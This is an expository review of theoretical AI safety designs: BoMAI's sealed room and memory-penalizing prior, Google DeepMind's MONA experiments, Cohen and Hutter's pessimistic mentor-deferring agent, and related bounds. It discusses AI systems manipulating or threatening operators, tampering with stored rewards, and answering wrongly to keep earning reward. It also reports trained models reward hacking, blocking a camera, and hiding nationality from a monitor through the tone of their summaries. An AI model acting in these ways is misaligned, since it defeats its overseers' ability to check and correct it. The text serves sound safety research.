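All the performance results depend on the Prior Support Assumption, which requires BoMAI's world-models to include the true environment and its candidate policies to include the mentor's policy. If either were missing, its weight would be 0, and computing the bound in Theorem 1 would require dividing by zero.

The assumption requires very long lists of world-models and policies. BoMAI's environment includes the operator, so the true world-model has to give the right probabilities for everything a person might type and every reward they might give. Operators also leave between episodes and return with new information, so the model has to cover the outside world as well. The list of policies must include one that behaves exactly as the mentor does. Cohen and colleagues suggest using the set of all computable functions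 for both lists. BoMAI then "has to simulate the entire world, alongside many other world-models", which is why they call the algorithm extremely intractable. A shorter list of world-models would make the calculation easier, but it would almost certainly leave out the true one, and the theorems don't cover an agent whose best model is only close to the truth.

Having the true model among BoMAI's candidates may not help much if its prior weight is tiny. The draft Cohen posted in 2019 used a prior that penalized slow computations, though the published paper replaced that prior. A commenter pointed out that an ordinary computer takes exponentially long to simulate quantum physics. An accurate model of the real world would therefore start with so little weight that BoMAI might never, in practice, receive enough evidence to prefer it. Cohen agreed that this was bad but said it did not affect the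 theorems.

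## BoMAI: the sealed room, the memory penalty and the safety proof

BoMAI's performance theorems do not limit what it might do to earn its reward, and it might earn more by taking control of the outside world than by answering the operator's questions. Cohen and colleagues try to remove that incentive with a sealed room that cuts each episode off from the outside world, and a prior that favors world-models in which the room works as intended.

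### The room

BoMAI runs on a computer in a room with one door, and the operator sits inside. No information can leave while the door is shut. When the operator presses the button to open it, the episode ends. The door unlocks only after BoMAI has received a reward of 0 and an empty observation for each remaining step. The door locks again when an operator starts the next episode. Every episode has a time limit.

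The argument that this setup makes outside power useless to BoMAI has four steps:

1. BoMAI chooses its actions only to maximize the current episode's reward.
2. Its actions cannot affect the outside world until the operator leaves, which ends the episode.
3. By then, BoMAI has already received all the rewards for that episode.
4. Changing the outside world therefore cannot increase the reward that BoMAI is trying to maximize.

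Suppose an episode has ten steps, and after step 4 BoMAI persuades the operator to leave and rig its future rewards. BoMAI loses all reward for the remaining six steps, and the rigged rewards come in later episodes, which don't count in its current plan. An agent that maximized reward over its whole lifetime would accept that loss to get the rigged rewards.

Cohen and colleagues include a human operator to give rewards, not as a safety measure. No program can yet score some tasks, such as proposing a promising research plan. For simpler tasks, an automatic system could give the rewards.

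Cohen and colleagues' design for the room is elaborate, though they put its cost well within the budget of a nation or a large company. The operator sits in a glass box surrounded by a near-vacuum, a concrete box, a second near-vacuum, and a second concrete box with a Faraday cage (a metal enclosure that blocks radio waves). The computer sits in the wall of the inner concrete box, where the operator can see the screen but can't reach the hardware. The operator types by blocking laser beams. If the pressure rises in either near-vacuum, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the whole structure. They consider the operator's job much safer than a coal miner's or an astronaut's.

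### Two readings of the same reward

BoMAI has to learn how the room works. It plans with its most probable world-model, so the room removes the incentive to seek outside power only if that model correctly describes where the reward comes from.

At least two models of the reward fit the data. In the first, the reward is the number the operator types. In the second, it is the number stored in the computer's memory. If the operator types 0.3 and nobody interferes, the computer stores 0.3, so both models predict the same reward. But a stored number can change later. Cohen and colleagues say the rewards are not set in stone but "set in silicon". An agent that believed the second model might trick the operator into starting a process, after leaving the room, that would overwrite the 0.3 with a 1. Under that model, the episode would then have earned a reward of 1, so the agent would have a reason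 to seek power outside the room.

The two models' predictions differ only for cases where someone tampers with the memory. Without tampering, no amount of experience can distinguish them. BoMAI's predictions about its own policy become accurate over time, but this doesn't rule out either model, since both may be accurate about that policy. Cohen and colleagues conclude that a causal diagram with no harmful incentives does not guarantee good behavior, because the agent may have learned a different diagram. The same caution applies to the diagrams in the 2019 work on reward tampering.

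### Making outside events expensive to model

The remedy is a prior that penalizes memory. Each world-model is a Turing machine, an idealized computer that reads and writes symbols on tapes. It reads BoMAI's actions from one tape and random bits from another, and writes observations and rewards on a third. Two more tapes provide working memory, one with ℓ cells and the other without limit. The machine alternates between two phases:

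- During an episode, it can read actions and write observations and rewards, but it cannot move along the unlimited tape.
- Between episodes, it can use the unlimited tape, but it cannot write any observations or rewards.

A model's starting weight is proportional to β^ℓ, where ℓ is the number of memory cells the model needs and β is a number between 0 and 1 chosen by the designer. Suppose the typed-number model needs 1,000 cells and the stored-number model needs 1,010. If nothing else differs, the stored-number model starts with 1/1,024 of the other's weight when β is 0.5, and 10⁻²⁰ of it when β is 0.01.

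The stored-number model should need more memory because it must produce an episode's rewards during the episode, although those rewards depend on what the operator does afterwards. It therefore has to simulate the outside world on the limited tape. If it worked out the consequences before the episode, it would have to store answers for many possible courses of the episode, because BoMAI would not have acted yet. The typed-number model can treat the outside world as frozen during the episode and then simulate the elapsed time on the unlimited tape. This also lets the list of models include the true environment, as the performance theorems require, however large the outside world is.

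In the journal version, Cohen and colleagues also count the machine's internal states as memory, since doubling their number is equivalent to adding a cell. They prove that the revised prior has finite entropy, which is required for the bound on exploration.

### What counts as a benign model

The safety theorem relies on a definition of a benign, or harmless, world-model. A real-world feature F assigns a number from 0 to 1 to states of the world. A world-model models F if, at every step of every action sequence, it gives each possible reward exactly the probability that F has the corresponding value. The model is benign if it models some feature whose value during an episode does not depend on outside events caused by BoMAI's actions in that episode. The number the operator types is one such feature, unlike the number in a memory cell a week later, which those events could affect.

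Read literally, this definition counts some dangerous models as benign. Suppose the stored-number model predicts that one particular message would lead the operator to arrange for tampering and so bring a reward of 1. Define a feature that equals 1 whenever that message is on the screen and otherwise equals the number the operator types. This feature lies entirely inside the room and matches the model's predictions, so the model counts as benign, even though an agent using it would send the message. The definition needs to be restricted to natural features, and the papers don't supply such a restriction, though Cohen and colleagues say that making their notion of a feature mathematically precise would be an enormous project.

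The Space Requirements Assumption is that, for small enough ε, every ε-accurate model that is not benign uses more memory than the true environment μ. A model is ε-accurate if, from some episode on, the probability it gives to any event in BoMAI's future under BoMAI's policy is within ε of the truth. The idea is that an accurate model has to represent the room anyway, so representing the outside world as well takes extra space.

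### The proof

Lemma 1 shows that as the memory penalty becomes more severe (β tends to 0), the probability that BoMAI's most probable model eventually always uses no more memory than μ tends to 1. The proof combines all the models that use more memory than μ into one weighted average, ρ. By a result that Hutter proved in 2009, the probability that ρ outpredicts μ by a factor of c or more infinitely often is at most 1/c. If μ starts with more than 1,000 times the weight of ρ, a larger model can overtake μ only when ρ outpredicts μ by a factor of more than 1,000, and the probability that this happens infinitely often is at most 0.1%.

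By Theorem 5, the probability that BoMAI's most probable model is eventually always benign tends to 1 as β tends to 0. Hutter's work guarantees that this model eventually becomes ε-accurate, and by Lemma 1 it is likely that the model is eventually no larger than μ. Under the Space Requirements Assumption, an accurate model that isn't benign must be larger than μ. An accurate model no larger than μ must therefore be benign.

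The order of the two limits matters because the designer fixes β before time runs to infinity. For any fixed β, there may be some chance of permanent failure that running BoMAI for longer does not remove. A smaller β reduces that chance but does not give a time by which BoMAI becomes safe.

Calculating a suitable β requires knowing μ's starting weight. Suppose each model's weight is v × β^ℓ, where v depends only on the program and the values of v sum to 1. The combined weight of all larger models, relative to μ, is then β/((1 − β)v), where v is the value for μ. If v is one in a million, β must be about one in a billion to reduce the failure probability to 0.1%. One in a million is a generous value for v, because a Solomonoff-style prior gives that weight to a program of only 20 bits.

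A penalty this strong slows learning severely. Suppose the true model needs 50 more cells than a crude one. With β at one in a billion, the true model's starting weight is smaller than the crude one's by a factor of 10⁴⁵⁰. If each episode's data were twice as likely under the true model, BoMAI would need about 1,500 episodes to give it more weight than the crude one, compared with about 50 if β were 0.5. If the data were only 1% more likely, BoMAI would need more than 100,000 episodes with β at one in a billion. A detailed model of a human operator would need far more than 50 additional cells.

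The penalty also loosens the bound on how often BoMAI asks its mentor for help, because that bound is inversely proportional to μ's starting weight. If the true environment uses 100 cells, lowering β from 0.5 to one in a billion raises the bound by more than 800 orders of magnitude. A smaller β makes eventual safety more likely but may greatly lengthen the period in which BoMAI plans with crude models that the theorem doesn't cover.

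### Evidence from the OpenAI Gym leaderboard

Cohen and colleagues looked for evidence that larger environments take more memory to model, using the public leaderboard of OpenAI Gym, a collection of test tasks for reinforcement learning. They measured an environment's size by the number of dimensions in its state, and an agent's memory by the width of its neural network's widest hidden layer. For each of ten tasks, they chose the agent with the least memory among those that scored above the median.

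Tasks with more dimensions generally needed more memory. The car-on-a-hill task, with two dimensions, needed a width of 20, and the lunar lander task, with eight, needed 64 or 128, depending on the version. Two walking-robot tasks with 24 dimensions needed 400 and 1,600.

This is weak evidence for the assumption. The fourfold gap between the two walking robots suggests that difficulty matters as well as size, and programmers often choose a layer's width by habit. Several of the agents used methods such as deep Q-learning, which estimate how good actions are without predicting the environment, so their networks are not world-models. The comparison is also between unrelated tasks, whereas the assumption requires that, for the same data, every accurate but harmful model be larger than the true one. Cohen and colleagues do not claim to settle the matter, and they propose a test in which one environment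 contains another.

### Before the limit

Cohen and colleagues offer only an informal argument about the period before BoMAI becomes safe. They argue that BoMAI would learn from early experience that opening the door ends its reward, and that the mentor could reinforce this through repetition. BoMAI would probably learn this long before it knew enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there.

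The lesson helps against simple plans to get the operator out of the room. But it doesn't distinguish between the two interpretations of reward, because the stored-number model also predicts zeros after the door opens, until someone changes the stored numbers.

In the forum discussion *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, Paul Christiano asked why the proof needed special machinery for memory. If two models disagree about what BoMAI will observe under its own policy, the wrong one loses weight. BoMAI could therefore act on a false belief about tampering only finitely many times, and would behave well from some episode onward. Cohen answered that he wanted a proof that didn't rely on BoMAI trying dangerous things and learning from the results. Christiano thought this aim was reasonable but went beyond what the theorem established. His objection is sound, since the theorem allows any finite number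 of dangerous episodes, and one could be catastrophic.

Cohen also suggested letting the mentor handle all the early episodes. This would not close the gap, because BoMAI would learn less about the effects of its own policy while the mentor was in charge. He expected any remaining danger in this period to come from confusion, as with a self-driving car, rather than from accurate plans to gain power.

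### Simpler models that are not benign

Cohen offered prizes for criticism of the draft. The largest, $120, went to Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI alignment, for pointing out that a short program might simulate aliens who accurately predict BoMAI's observations. Such a program could be simpler than a direct description of the room. Once it became BoMAI's preferred model, the aliens could make a false prediction to steer BoMAI's actions.

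Christiano showed that the draft's penalty on slow computations would have almost no effect for an extremely long time. A program could compute its predictions for the first N episodes in advance and store them in a table. The instruction to do this would add only a few bits to the program's description but avoid most of the penalty. He estimated that the penalty would begin to matter only after BB(10¹²) episodes, where BB is the busy beaver function, which grows faster than any computable function. Cohen conceded the point and estimated a chance of about one in five, which he considered very high, that scheming simulated agents would dominate BoMAI's beliefs at some finite time.

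The published paper penalizes memory use, which counts against large tables but does not clearly exclude the aliens. A program could simulate them between episodes, when memory use is not penalized, and load only a compact set of predictions for the next episode. The paper rules this out by assuming that any such program, if accurate, would still need more memory than the true model (the Space Requirements Assumption).

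### Leaks from the room

The four-step argument fails if information can leave during an episode. Cohen and colleagues assume that information can travel only by light, gravitational waves, vibrations or packets of matter, and that the operator cannot start a nuclear reaction with only a body and clothes. They also consider neutrinos, subatomic particles that pass through almost everything, but a person blocks only about one every few years, too few to carry a useful signal.

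The hardest leak to stop is vibration through the support holding up the glass box. The paper proposes canceling most of it and masking the rest with random noise, but leaves the engineering unsolved. The proof also assumes that nobody has tampered with the computer running BoMAI. If the room leaked, BoMAI could use an accurate world-model to find ways to raise its reward within the episode through the outside world, so better learning would make it more dangerous.

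### Persuasion, threats and wrong answers

Dai's other main objection was that BoMAI would manipulate the operator's mind if this brought the highest reward. He thought it more than 90% likely that hypnosis or a similar kind of persuasion would be the best strategy if the episodes and answers were long enough. BoMAI might, for instance, persuade the operator to adopt a worldview that called for generous rewards. The operator could then spread that worldview outside the room and do lasting harm to humanity, even though BoMAI was not aiming for that effect.

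Cohen replied that an extreme outcome is unlikely when nothing is optimizing for it, and that most people with an unusual motive can't take over the world. He suggested adding a second operator who would watch the first for signs of hypnosis and could end the episode. He also argued that if a manipulation succeeded without causing a catastrophe, people could change the setup and try again. Dai answered that if each new attempt blocked only the last form of manipulation, repeated attempts would raise the chance of encountering a catastrophic one. They did not resolve the disagreement. Dai also objected to calling the whole agent "benign", and Cohen changed the term to "unambitious". This fits the theorem better because the theorem limits BoMAI's aims but not the side effects of its words.

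BoMAI might also try to influence the operator more directly, by threatening to cause harm outside the room unless it gets high reward. Cohen and colleagues reply that BoMAI can act outside only through the operator, who could make the threat empty by doing nothing after leaving. This reply works against an open threat if the operator stays calm, but less well if BoMAI has misled the operator about which actions are harmful.

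The sealed room can give BoMAI an incentive to answer wrongly. In Dai's example, an operator describes symptoms and asks whether they need emergency treatment. If the true answer is yes, BoMAI has a reason to say no, because the operator would leave after hearing yes and BoMAI would receive no reward for the rest of the episode.

For questions that can wait, Cohen and colleagues propose asking BoMAI for a solution in one episode and for the best argument against it in the next. Dai pointed out that the second answer would also be optimized to sound convincing, so the operator would need a reply to that argument, and then a reply to the reply, through an exponentially growing tree. The journal version describes two variants that might work better:

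- In the first, two agents debate a yes-or-no question in the same room. One earns the reward if the operator decides yes and the other if the operator decides no. Both lose if the door opens early, so neither has a reason to seek outside power to settle the debate.
- In the second, the operator ends each episode by giving a probability for some future event, and the agent tries to make that forecast accurate. If the event happens, a forecast of 0.8 scores ln 0.8 = −0.22, and a forecast of 0.5 scores −0.69. The agent's model treats the record of what happened as independent of its actions, so it sees no way to rig the results.

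The second variant rewards useful information more directly, but neither comes with a proof that its answers will be true.

### MONA: short horizons in trained systems

Nobody can run BoMAI, but researchers can train real systems with short horizons. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tested myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. The method is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns high reward through a series of actions that its designers would not want.

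Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with the rewards that follow it. MONA credits it with only two quantities:

r_MONA = r^I + r^A

Here r^I is the immediate reward and r^A is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later, made without seeing its consequences. BoMAI plans over a whole episode and relies on a room to block later effects. MONA usually optimizes over a single step and needs no room, because training never rewards an action for what happens afterwards. Farquhar and colleagues use a causal diagram to prove that a MONA agent has an incentive to control the present state, reward and approval, but not any later state or reward. The agent may still try to manipulate the overseer's present approval.

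The MONA paper compares MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments. In the first, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then code to pass them. Another model scored the tests for correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. Over ten training runs with different random seeds, ordinary training produced correct but trivial tests and code that passed them without solving the full problem. Training with MONA earned less measured reward but produced better code, as judged by separate high-quality tests.

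In the second environment, the model wrote a summary of a loan application that was meant to omit the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the summary alone. In the artificial data, nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the sign of the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. Over five runs, the ordinarily trained model learned to hide the nationality in the tone of its summaries. For example, it described an English applicant's finances more negatively than a Welsh applicant's when the two were otherwise identical. A monitor that penalized mentions of nationality caught almost none of this. The model trained with MONA scored about as well as possible without using nationality, and changing the applicant's nationality did not affect its decisions.

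The monitor probably did not cause the model to conceal the information. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's reward so that it favored mentions of nationality, and the ordinarily trained model still concealed nationality. Farquhar and colleagues think the model already tended to avoid such mentions before this training.

The third environment was a small grid in which the agent was meant to push one box into a hole. It received a reward of 1 for each box it pushed in and lost 0.01 for each step. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box falling in. Agents with long horizons used a box to block the camera's view and then pushed both boxes into the hole. With accurate approval, the one-step MONA agent pushed in one box as intended. With noisy approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but even with heavy noise some horizons gave good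 results without hacking.

These results support the claim that a short horizon can remove the motive to prepare later reward hacks, even when the overseer can't detect them. The evidence is limited because the language-model tasks had only two steps and the researchers designed all three environments to make hacking possible. They also told the programming model to write incorrect solutions at first, so that training had something to improve. The experiments don't test BoMAI's memory prior, because the method does not choose among explicit world-models.

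In another loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues replaced the overseer's judgment with the result of letting a fixed copy of the model make the decision. Hacking returned, because the trained model learned to write summaries whose tone influenced the fixed copy. A short horizon therefore isn't enough to prevent hacking if the approval depends on what happens later.

MONA also does not prevent hacks that take a single step, such as code that lists the expected answer to each test. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that designers use the longest steps they can still evaluate accurately. The method may also reduce performance, since an overseer would not approve a brilliant action that nobody understood in advance. Their example is move 37 by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, in its second game against Lee Sedol. The move looked like a blunder to top players until after the game. They intend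 MONA for future systems whose plans people can no longer check, and do not recommend it for current ones.

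## The pessimistic agent that defers to a mentor

BoMAI's safety depends on a sealed room and on a goal that ends with each episode. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) designed an idealized agent that needs neither. It plans over its whole future in the open world, but judges each policy by the worst result any plausible world-model predicts. They proved that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause a given kind of event, even if its designers can't define that event.

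### Planning for the worst plausible world

Like AIXI, the agent keeps a list of world-models and updates their weights by Bayes' rule. The designer chooses a number β between 0 and 1. At each step, the agent ranks the models by weight and collects them from the top down until their combined weight exceeds β. If M_β stands for this collection, the agent follows

π_β = the policy π with the highest minimum of V(π, ν | history) over all ν in M_β

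That minimum is the policy's pessimistic value. Rewards and values both range from 0 to 1, so the worst possible future has a value of 0.

Suppose three models have weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A familiar action is worth 0.6 in all of them. A novel action is worth 0.9 in the first, 0.8 in the second and 0 in the third. If β is 0.85, the agent considers only the first two models, because their combined weight of 0.9 exceeds β. The novel action then has a pessimistic value of 0.8, so the agent takes it. If β is 0.95, the agent considers all three models. The novel action's pessimistic value drops to 0, so the agent takes the familiar one. AIXI would take the novel action, because its weighted average value is 0.78.

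A model's weight affects only whether it is included in the collection. An included model with weight 0.06 can prevent an action just as one with weight 0.6 can. The agent becomes less cautious when evidence removes the pessimistic models from the collection. If the next two percepts are each half as likely under the third model as under the others, its weight falls to about 0.03. The first two models then have 97% of the total weight, so the third is excluded even at β = 0.95, and the agent takes the novel action.

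With β close to 0, the collection shrinks to the single most probable model, and the agent chooses policies much as BoMAI does. With β close to 1, it resembles older methods that always assume the worst. Cohen and Hutter cite 2003 experiments by Chris Gaskett in which such extreme pessimism did more harm than good. Their rule reverses an earlier one by Peter Sunehag and Hutter, whose optimistic agent is encouraged to explore because it judges a policy by its best result in a set of models.

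### When the agent hands over to the mentor

An agent that avoids novelty would learn little, so the mentor supplies the exploration. At each step, the agent decides whether to defer as follows:

1. It draws one world-model and one candidate mentor policy at random, according to their current weights.
2. It calculates X, the value of that mentor policy in that world-model.
3. It calculates Y, the pessimistic value of its own best policy.
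4. It draws a random positive number Z, for example uniformly between 0 and 2.
5. It defers if X is greater than Y + Z, or if Y is 0.

In the example with β = 0.95, Y is 0.6. If the agent is sure that the mentor would take the novel action, X is 0.9 with probability 0.6 and 0.8 with probability 0.3. X then exceeds Y by 0.3 or 0.2, and these differences are greater than Z with probability 0.15 and 0.1 respectively. The agent therefore defers with probability 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.12. If the mentor then takes the novel action and it turns out well, the third model loses weight. Unlike BoMAI, which asks for help when it expects to learn from the mentor, this agent asks when the mentor might get more reward.

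Z must sometimes be arbitrarily small, so that even a slight advantage can lead the agent to defer. It must also sometimes exceed 1, the largest possible advantage, so that the agent keeps some chance of acting for itself.

The rule for Y = 0 covers cases where the agent can't rank its options by worst-case value. Suppose one of the collected models predicts that all reward will stop forever at step 1,000. At that step every policy has a pessimistic value of 0, so the agent defers. If the operators then give a positive reward, they refute the model and the agent can carry on.

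Cohen and Hutter therefore assume that actual rewards never fall below some fixed positive number, although the agent still believes a reward of 0 is possible. If the operators started giving rewards of 0, the agent might not rule out its pessimistic model and might call the mentor indefinitely. In a forum post with the same title as the paper (2020), Cohen notes that this would undermine the performance results but not the safety results.

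### Matching the mentor

In the limit, the value of the agent's policy is at least as high as that of the mentor's (Corollary 6), and the probability that the agent defers tends to 0 (Corollary 7). Like the theorems about Mentee, both results hold with probability 1 and assume that the agent's lists contain the true environment and the mentor's actual policy.

Over time, every world-model either comes to agree with the truth about what the agent will observe or loses all its weight. Cohen and Hutter begin their proof with a lemma showing that the models in M_β eventually all agree with the truth at the same time, even though the set's membership changes from step to step. The agent's pessimistic estimate of its own policy's value therefore approaches the true value.

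Suppose that the mentor's policy beats the agent's by 0.1 infinitely often. Each time, the agent has at least some fixed chance of drawing the true pair of world-model and mentor policy, drawing a small Z, and deferring. It therefore keeps seeing what the mentor's next action leads to, and its models learn to predict this. If the advantage came from that action, it would show up in the pessimistic value, and the agent would take the action itself. The advantage must therefore come later, and the same argument applies to each later step in turn. But if each reward counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, all the rewards 22 or more steps ahead make up less than 0.1 of the total value. The advantage can't keep moving into the future, so the supposition is false.

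Neither corollary gives a time by which the agent catches up with its mentor. Corollary 7, like BoMAI's bound on exploration, also lets the agent keep querying the mentor forever, although Rohin Shah wrote in his review for the Alignment Newsletter that the number of queries is finite.

### Why the agent respects precedent

An event E is a set of histories that each end in an action, and E happens when the history up to and including the latest action belongs to that set. Cohen and Hutter's Probably Respecting Precedent theorem (Theorem 11) covers the agent's whole lifetime. As β approaches 1, so does the probability that the agent never causes E for the first time. In that case, either E never happens or the mentor causes it first.

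The proof relies on a world-model μ_E that copies the true environment μ until E happens and then gives a reward of 0 forever. μ_E is the opposite of the worlds that doom the asymptotically optimal agent, in which an untried action might lead to maximal reward forever.

1. Until E happens, μ and μ_E give the same probability to everything the agent sees, so the ratio of their weights stays fixed.
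2. If μ_E's weight exceeds 1 − β, the other models together hold less than β, and the agent can't complete its collection without μ_E.
3. With μ_E in the collection, any policy whose next action causes E has a pessimistic value of 0. If another policy has a higher one, the agent chooses that policy or defers. If none does, Y is 0 and the agent defers.
4. The agent can therefore fail only if μ_E's weight sinks to 1 − β or lower. This weight rises and falls with μ's. By the same inequality as in BoMAI's proof, the probability that μ's weight ever falls to 1/c of its starting value is at most 1/c.

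Together these steps give the bound

probability that the agent is the first to cause E ≤ (1 − β) / w(μ_E)

where w(μ_E) is the starting weight of μ_E.

If that weight is one in a million, a 1% bound requires 1 − β to be 10⁻⁸, so β must be 0.99999999.

A single β covers many events at once. The proof can fail only if μ's weight falls too low; otherwise, the agent respects precedent for every event whose μ_E started with a weight of at least one in a million. But assuming a starting weight that high is optimistic, as it was for BoMAI. Under a Solomonoff-style prior, the 1% bound for a model of 100 bits would require 1 − β to be about 10⁻³². The designer also can't calculate the required β, since that requires knowing the true environment.

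Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor take every action for a long initial period, then using the resulting weights as the new starting weights. If μ had half of the total weight by then, and μ_E had a thousandth of μ's weight, a β of 0.999995 would be enough. But no amount of watching can rule out models that differ from μ only in the consequences of actions the mentor never takes, as in the cliff example, so the initial period may help only up to a point.

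### What the mentor would never do

Corollary 12 applies the theorem to the event that the agent takes an action which the mentor would take with probability 0 in the same situation. The mentor never causes this event, and the agent is probably never the first to cause it, so it probably never happens. This assumes that a program can recognize such actions within the limits discussed below. The result is strong for a mentor who follows strict rules but much weaker for a person who might, very rarely, do almost anything, since few of that person's possible actions have probability 0.

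Corollary 14 shows that, with at least the probability that Theorem 11 guarantees, every policy has zero pessimistic value at the moment when it would first cause E, so the agent has no incentive to cause E. A plan that leads up to E may still look attractive for the reward it earns on the way, but the agent reconsiders at every step and would abandon the plan before causing E.

The agent can still behave differently from its mentor. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, a mentor chooses between heads and tails by flipping a fair coin. The reward is 1 for heads and 1/2 for tails, so the mentor's policy has a value of 0.75. They prove in Theorem 15 that, for any β, the agent's long-run share of heads is greater than 1/2 with probability 1.

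The proof uses Corollary 6. At every late step, the agent's value must be near or above 0.75, including at steps where it picks tails. If it then alternated between heads and tails, with a discount of 0.9 per step, its value from that point would be 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9/1.9, or about 0.74. That is too low, so each tails must soon be followed by a stretch with more heads than tails.

An observer could compare the hypothesis that a coin is fair with the hypothesis that it is slightly biased. With the agent in charge, the observer will, with probability 1, eventually become 99% sure that the coin isn't fair. If the mentor made every choice, this would happen only with a small probability.

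Theorem 11 still holds in this example. At a high β, the mentor will probably make the flip that convinces the observer, but only because the agent's earlier choices brought the record close to that point. The theorem therefore protects best against events that the mentor would never cause in any situation. If the mentor alone would cause an event only rarely, the theorem doesn't guarantee that the event will stay rare.

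### Which events the theorem covers

The agent's list of world-models must include μ_E, so Cohen and Hutter include every model that a program can run within certain limits on time and memory. A program for μ_E has to run μ and also check at every step whether E has happened, so the check must fit within those limits too. If the limit is polynomial time, for instance, the theorem covers every event that a program can recognize in polynomial time from the history and the latest action.

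Designers therefore need only an upper bound on how hard an event is to recognize, not a definition of it. One of Cohen's examples is that everyone is probably about to be dead. The true environment must fit within the same limits, and looser limits divide the agent's belief among more models.

Harm often comes some time after the action that causes it, so the choice of event matters. Suppose E is the event that the agent's camera shows a fire and someone then takes another action. The agent could drop a match and see flames. Every policy would then have value 0 under μ_E, so the agent would call the mentor, whose next action would complete E. The theorem would still hold, although the agent started the fire. The agent would have little reason to do this, because there is no reward under μ_E after the fire appears, but the theorem doesn't exclude it.

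A better choice for E is an action that will probably start a fire. Cohen points out in his post that such an event happens as soon as the agent acts, so the theorem applies to it directly. But recognizing such an action requires predicting its consequences, which may take more computation than recognizing flames.

The theorem also does not cover harm that has a precedent. If a mentor driving a car once runs a red light and still receives a reward, that reward refutes the model in which running red lights ends all reward. The agent is then free to run red lights. Running one at twice the speed limit may still be unprecedented, but this event takes longer to describe, so preventing it requires a higher β.

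The agent avoids causing unprecedented good events just as it avoids causing unprecedented disasters. In *"How conservative" should the partial maximisers be?* (2020), Stuart Armstrong imagines an AI that finds an unexpected red button connected to nuclear weapons. The right choice depends on whether the button starts a launch or cancels one. A commenter on Cohen's post similarly argued that this agent could not be led to take extreme action even by extreme circumstances.

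If a very pessimistic agent's collection of models included one in which pressing the button ended all reward and another in which leaving it alone did, the agent would value every policy at 0 and call the mentor. This helps only if the mentor knows what the button does and can respond in time.

### Whether a safe setting is a useful one

Cohen writes that he doesn't know how useful the agent would be at a β high enough for people to be confident in its safety. A more pessimistic agent needs more observations before it starts to act, and is almost certainly less likely to surpass its mentor.

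Shah thought risk aversion in new situations was a valuable route to safety. But he doubted that any method that doesn't account for human values could both rule out all catastrophes and be useful enough to replace other AI techniques. He had the same doubt about impact measures, which penalize an AI for changing the world too much.

Cohen and Hutter reply informally that they expect a 99% pessimistic agent to act on any pattern that its observations make more than 99% certain. How far it surpasses a human mentor then depends on how often people overlook such patterns, which Cohen and Hutter hesitantly suggest is very often. But 99% is far below the 99.999999% that the theorem required in the example above. At the higher level, the agent would be guaranteed to act on a pattern only if it gave the alternatives a total probability of less than one in 100 million, and few patterns in medicine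 or business are so certain.

A lower β might be enough to stop the agent from seizing control of its reward. Suppose one model, with weight 0.7, predicts that reward depends on which keys someone presses on a certain keyboard. Another, with weight 0.3, predicts that it depends on how satisfied the operators are. Honest work is worth 0.6 in both models. Taking over the keyboard is worth 1 in the first model but 0.05 in the second, because the operators would be unhappy. The weighted average for a takeover is 0.715, so AIXI would attempt it. An agent with β = 0.8 includes both models, gives the takeover a pessimistic value of 0.05, and does the honest work.

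This protection fails if the satisfaction model has too little weight to enter the collection. Cohen and Hutter present the argument only to motivate pessimism, and say people should demand more rigor from reassuring arguments than from worrying ones.

Armstrong also objected that there is no principled way to choose β. Designers know roughly how the agent behaves at the extremes, where it either pursues its given reward without restraint or is totally conservative. Between those extremes, the outcome may become much worse by human standards at some point that nobody can locate, because nobody can fully specify those standards. A setting that works in one possible world may be disastrous in another. Theorem 11 addresses part of this objection, since a higher β always lowers the bound on failure. Setting β too high makes the agent less useful, however, and the theorem doesn't establish how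 much caution is enough.

### A finite bound from a sane advisor

A year earlier, Vanessa Kosoy had obtained a stronger guarantee under stronger assumptions. In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, the environment is a Markov decision process with finitely many states. The agent begins with N equally likely hypotheses, each describing both the environment and the advisor, who acts as the mentor. The advisor must be "sane", meaning that in every state the advisor avoids all actions that destroy long-run value and has more than some fixed chance of taking an optimal one.

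Kosoy's agent divides time into intervals. At the start of each interval, it samples a hypothesis from its beliefs and plans to follow the best policy for that hypothesis. It discards any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold. Before it acts, it checks whether every remaining hypothesis gives the advisor some chance of taking that action. If one doesn't, the action might lead into a trap, so the agent delegates to the advisor. The agent can therefore judge an action safe without having seen the advisor take it in that state.

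Kosoy measures regret against the best possible policy from the first step, so falling into a trap counts as a failure. Her bound on normalized regret shrinks with the fourth root of 1 − γ, where γ, the discount factor, is the weight of each reward relative to the one before. If the agent's horizon, 1/(1 − γ), grows 10,000 times longer, the bound on regret becomes ten times smaller and the bound on the likely number of delegations becomes ten times larger. An agent that always delegated could not achieve this regret bound, because even an advisor who acts at random can count as sane where every action is safe, and the agent then has to do better than its advisor.

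The bound is informative only for very long horizons. It contains a factor of N to the power 1.5, which is 1,000 for 100 hypotheses. Ignoring the other factors, the bound then guarantees nothing until the horizon exceeds a trillion steps. The designer must also set the agent's parameters for a particular γ in advance.

Cohen and Hutter allow infinitely many hypotheses, environments that depend on the whole history, and mentors who are neither safe nor skilled. In exchange for this generality, they compare the agent only with its mentor, starting from whatever situation the agent has reached, and they do not say how fast the agent learns.

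### Bounding harm one action at a time

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), by Yoshua Bengio, Cohen and others, applies the same mathematics to a predictor instead of an agent. The predictor weighs theories of the world, each giving a probability that a proposed action would cause a specified kind of harm.

The true theory's weight can fall through bad luck, just as μ's can. With probability at least 1 − δ, it never falls below δ times its starting weight. If the predictor keeps every theory whose weight exceeds some threshold below that level, the true one will probably always be among them. The highest probability of harm that any of these theories gives is then an upper bound on the real probability.

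If the true theory starts with a weight of 0.001 and δ is 0.01, the threshold must be below 10⁻⁵. If the most pessimistic remaining theory gives an action a 0.2% chance of causing harm, the real chance is at most 0.2%, unless the true theory has dropped out. The chance of that ever happening is at most 1%. The guarantee covers every step and every action, including actions nobody has tried.

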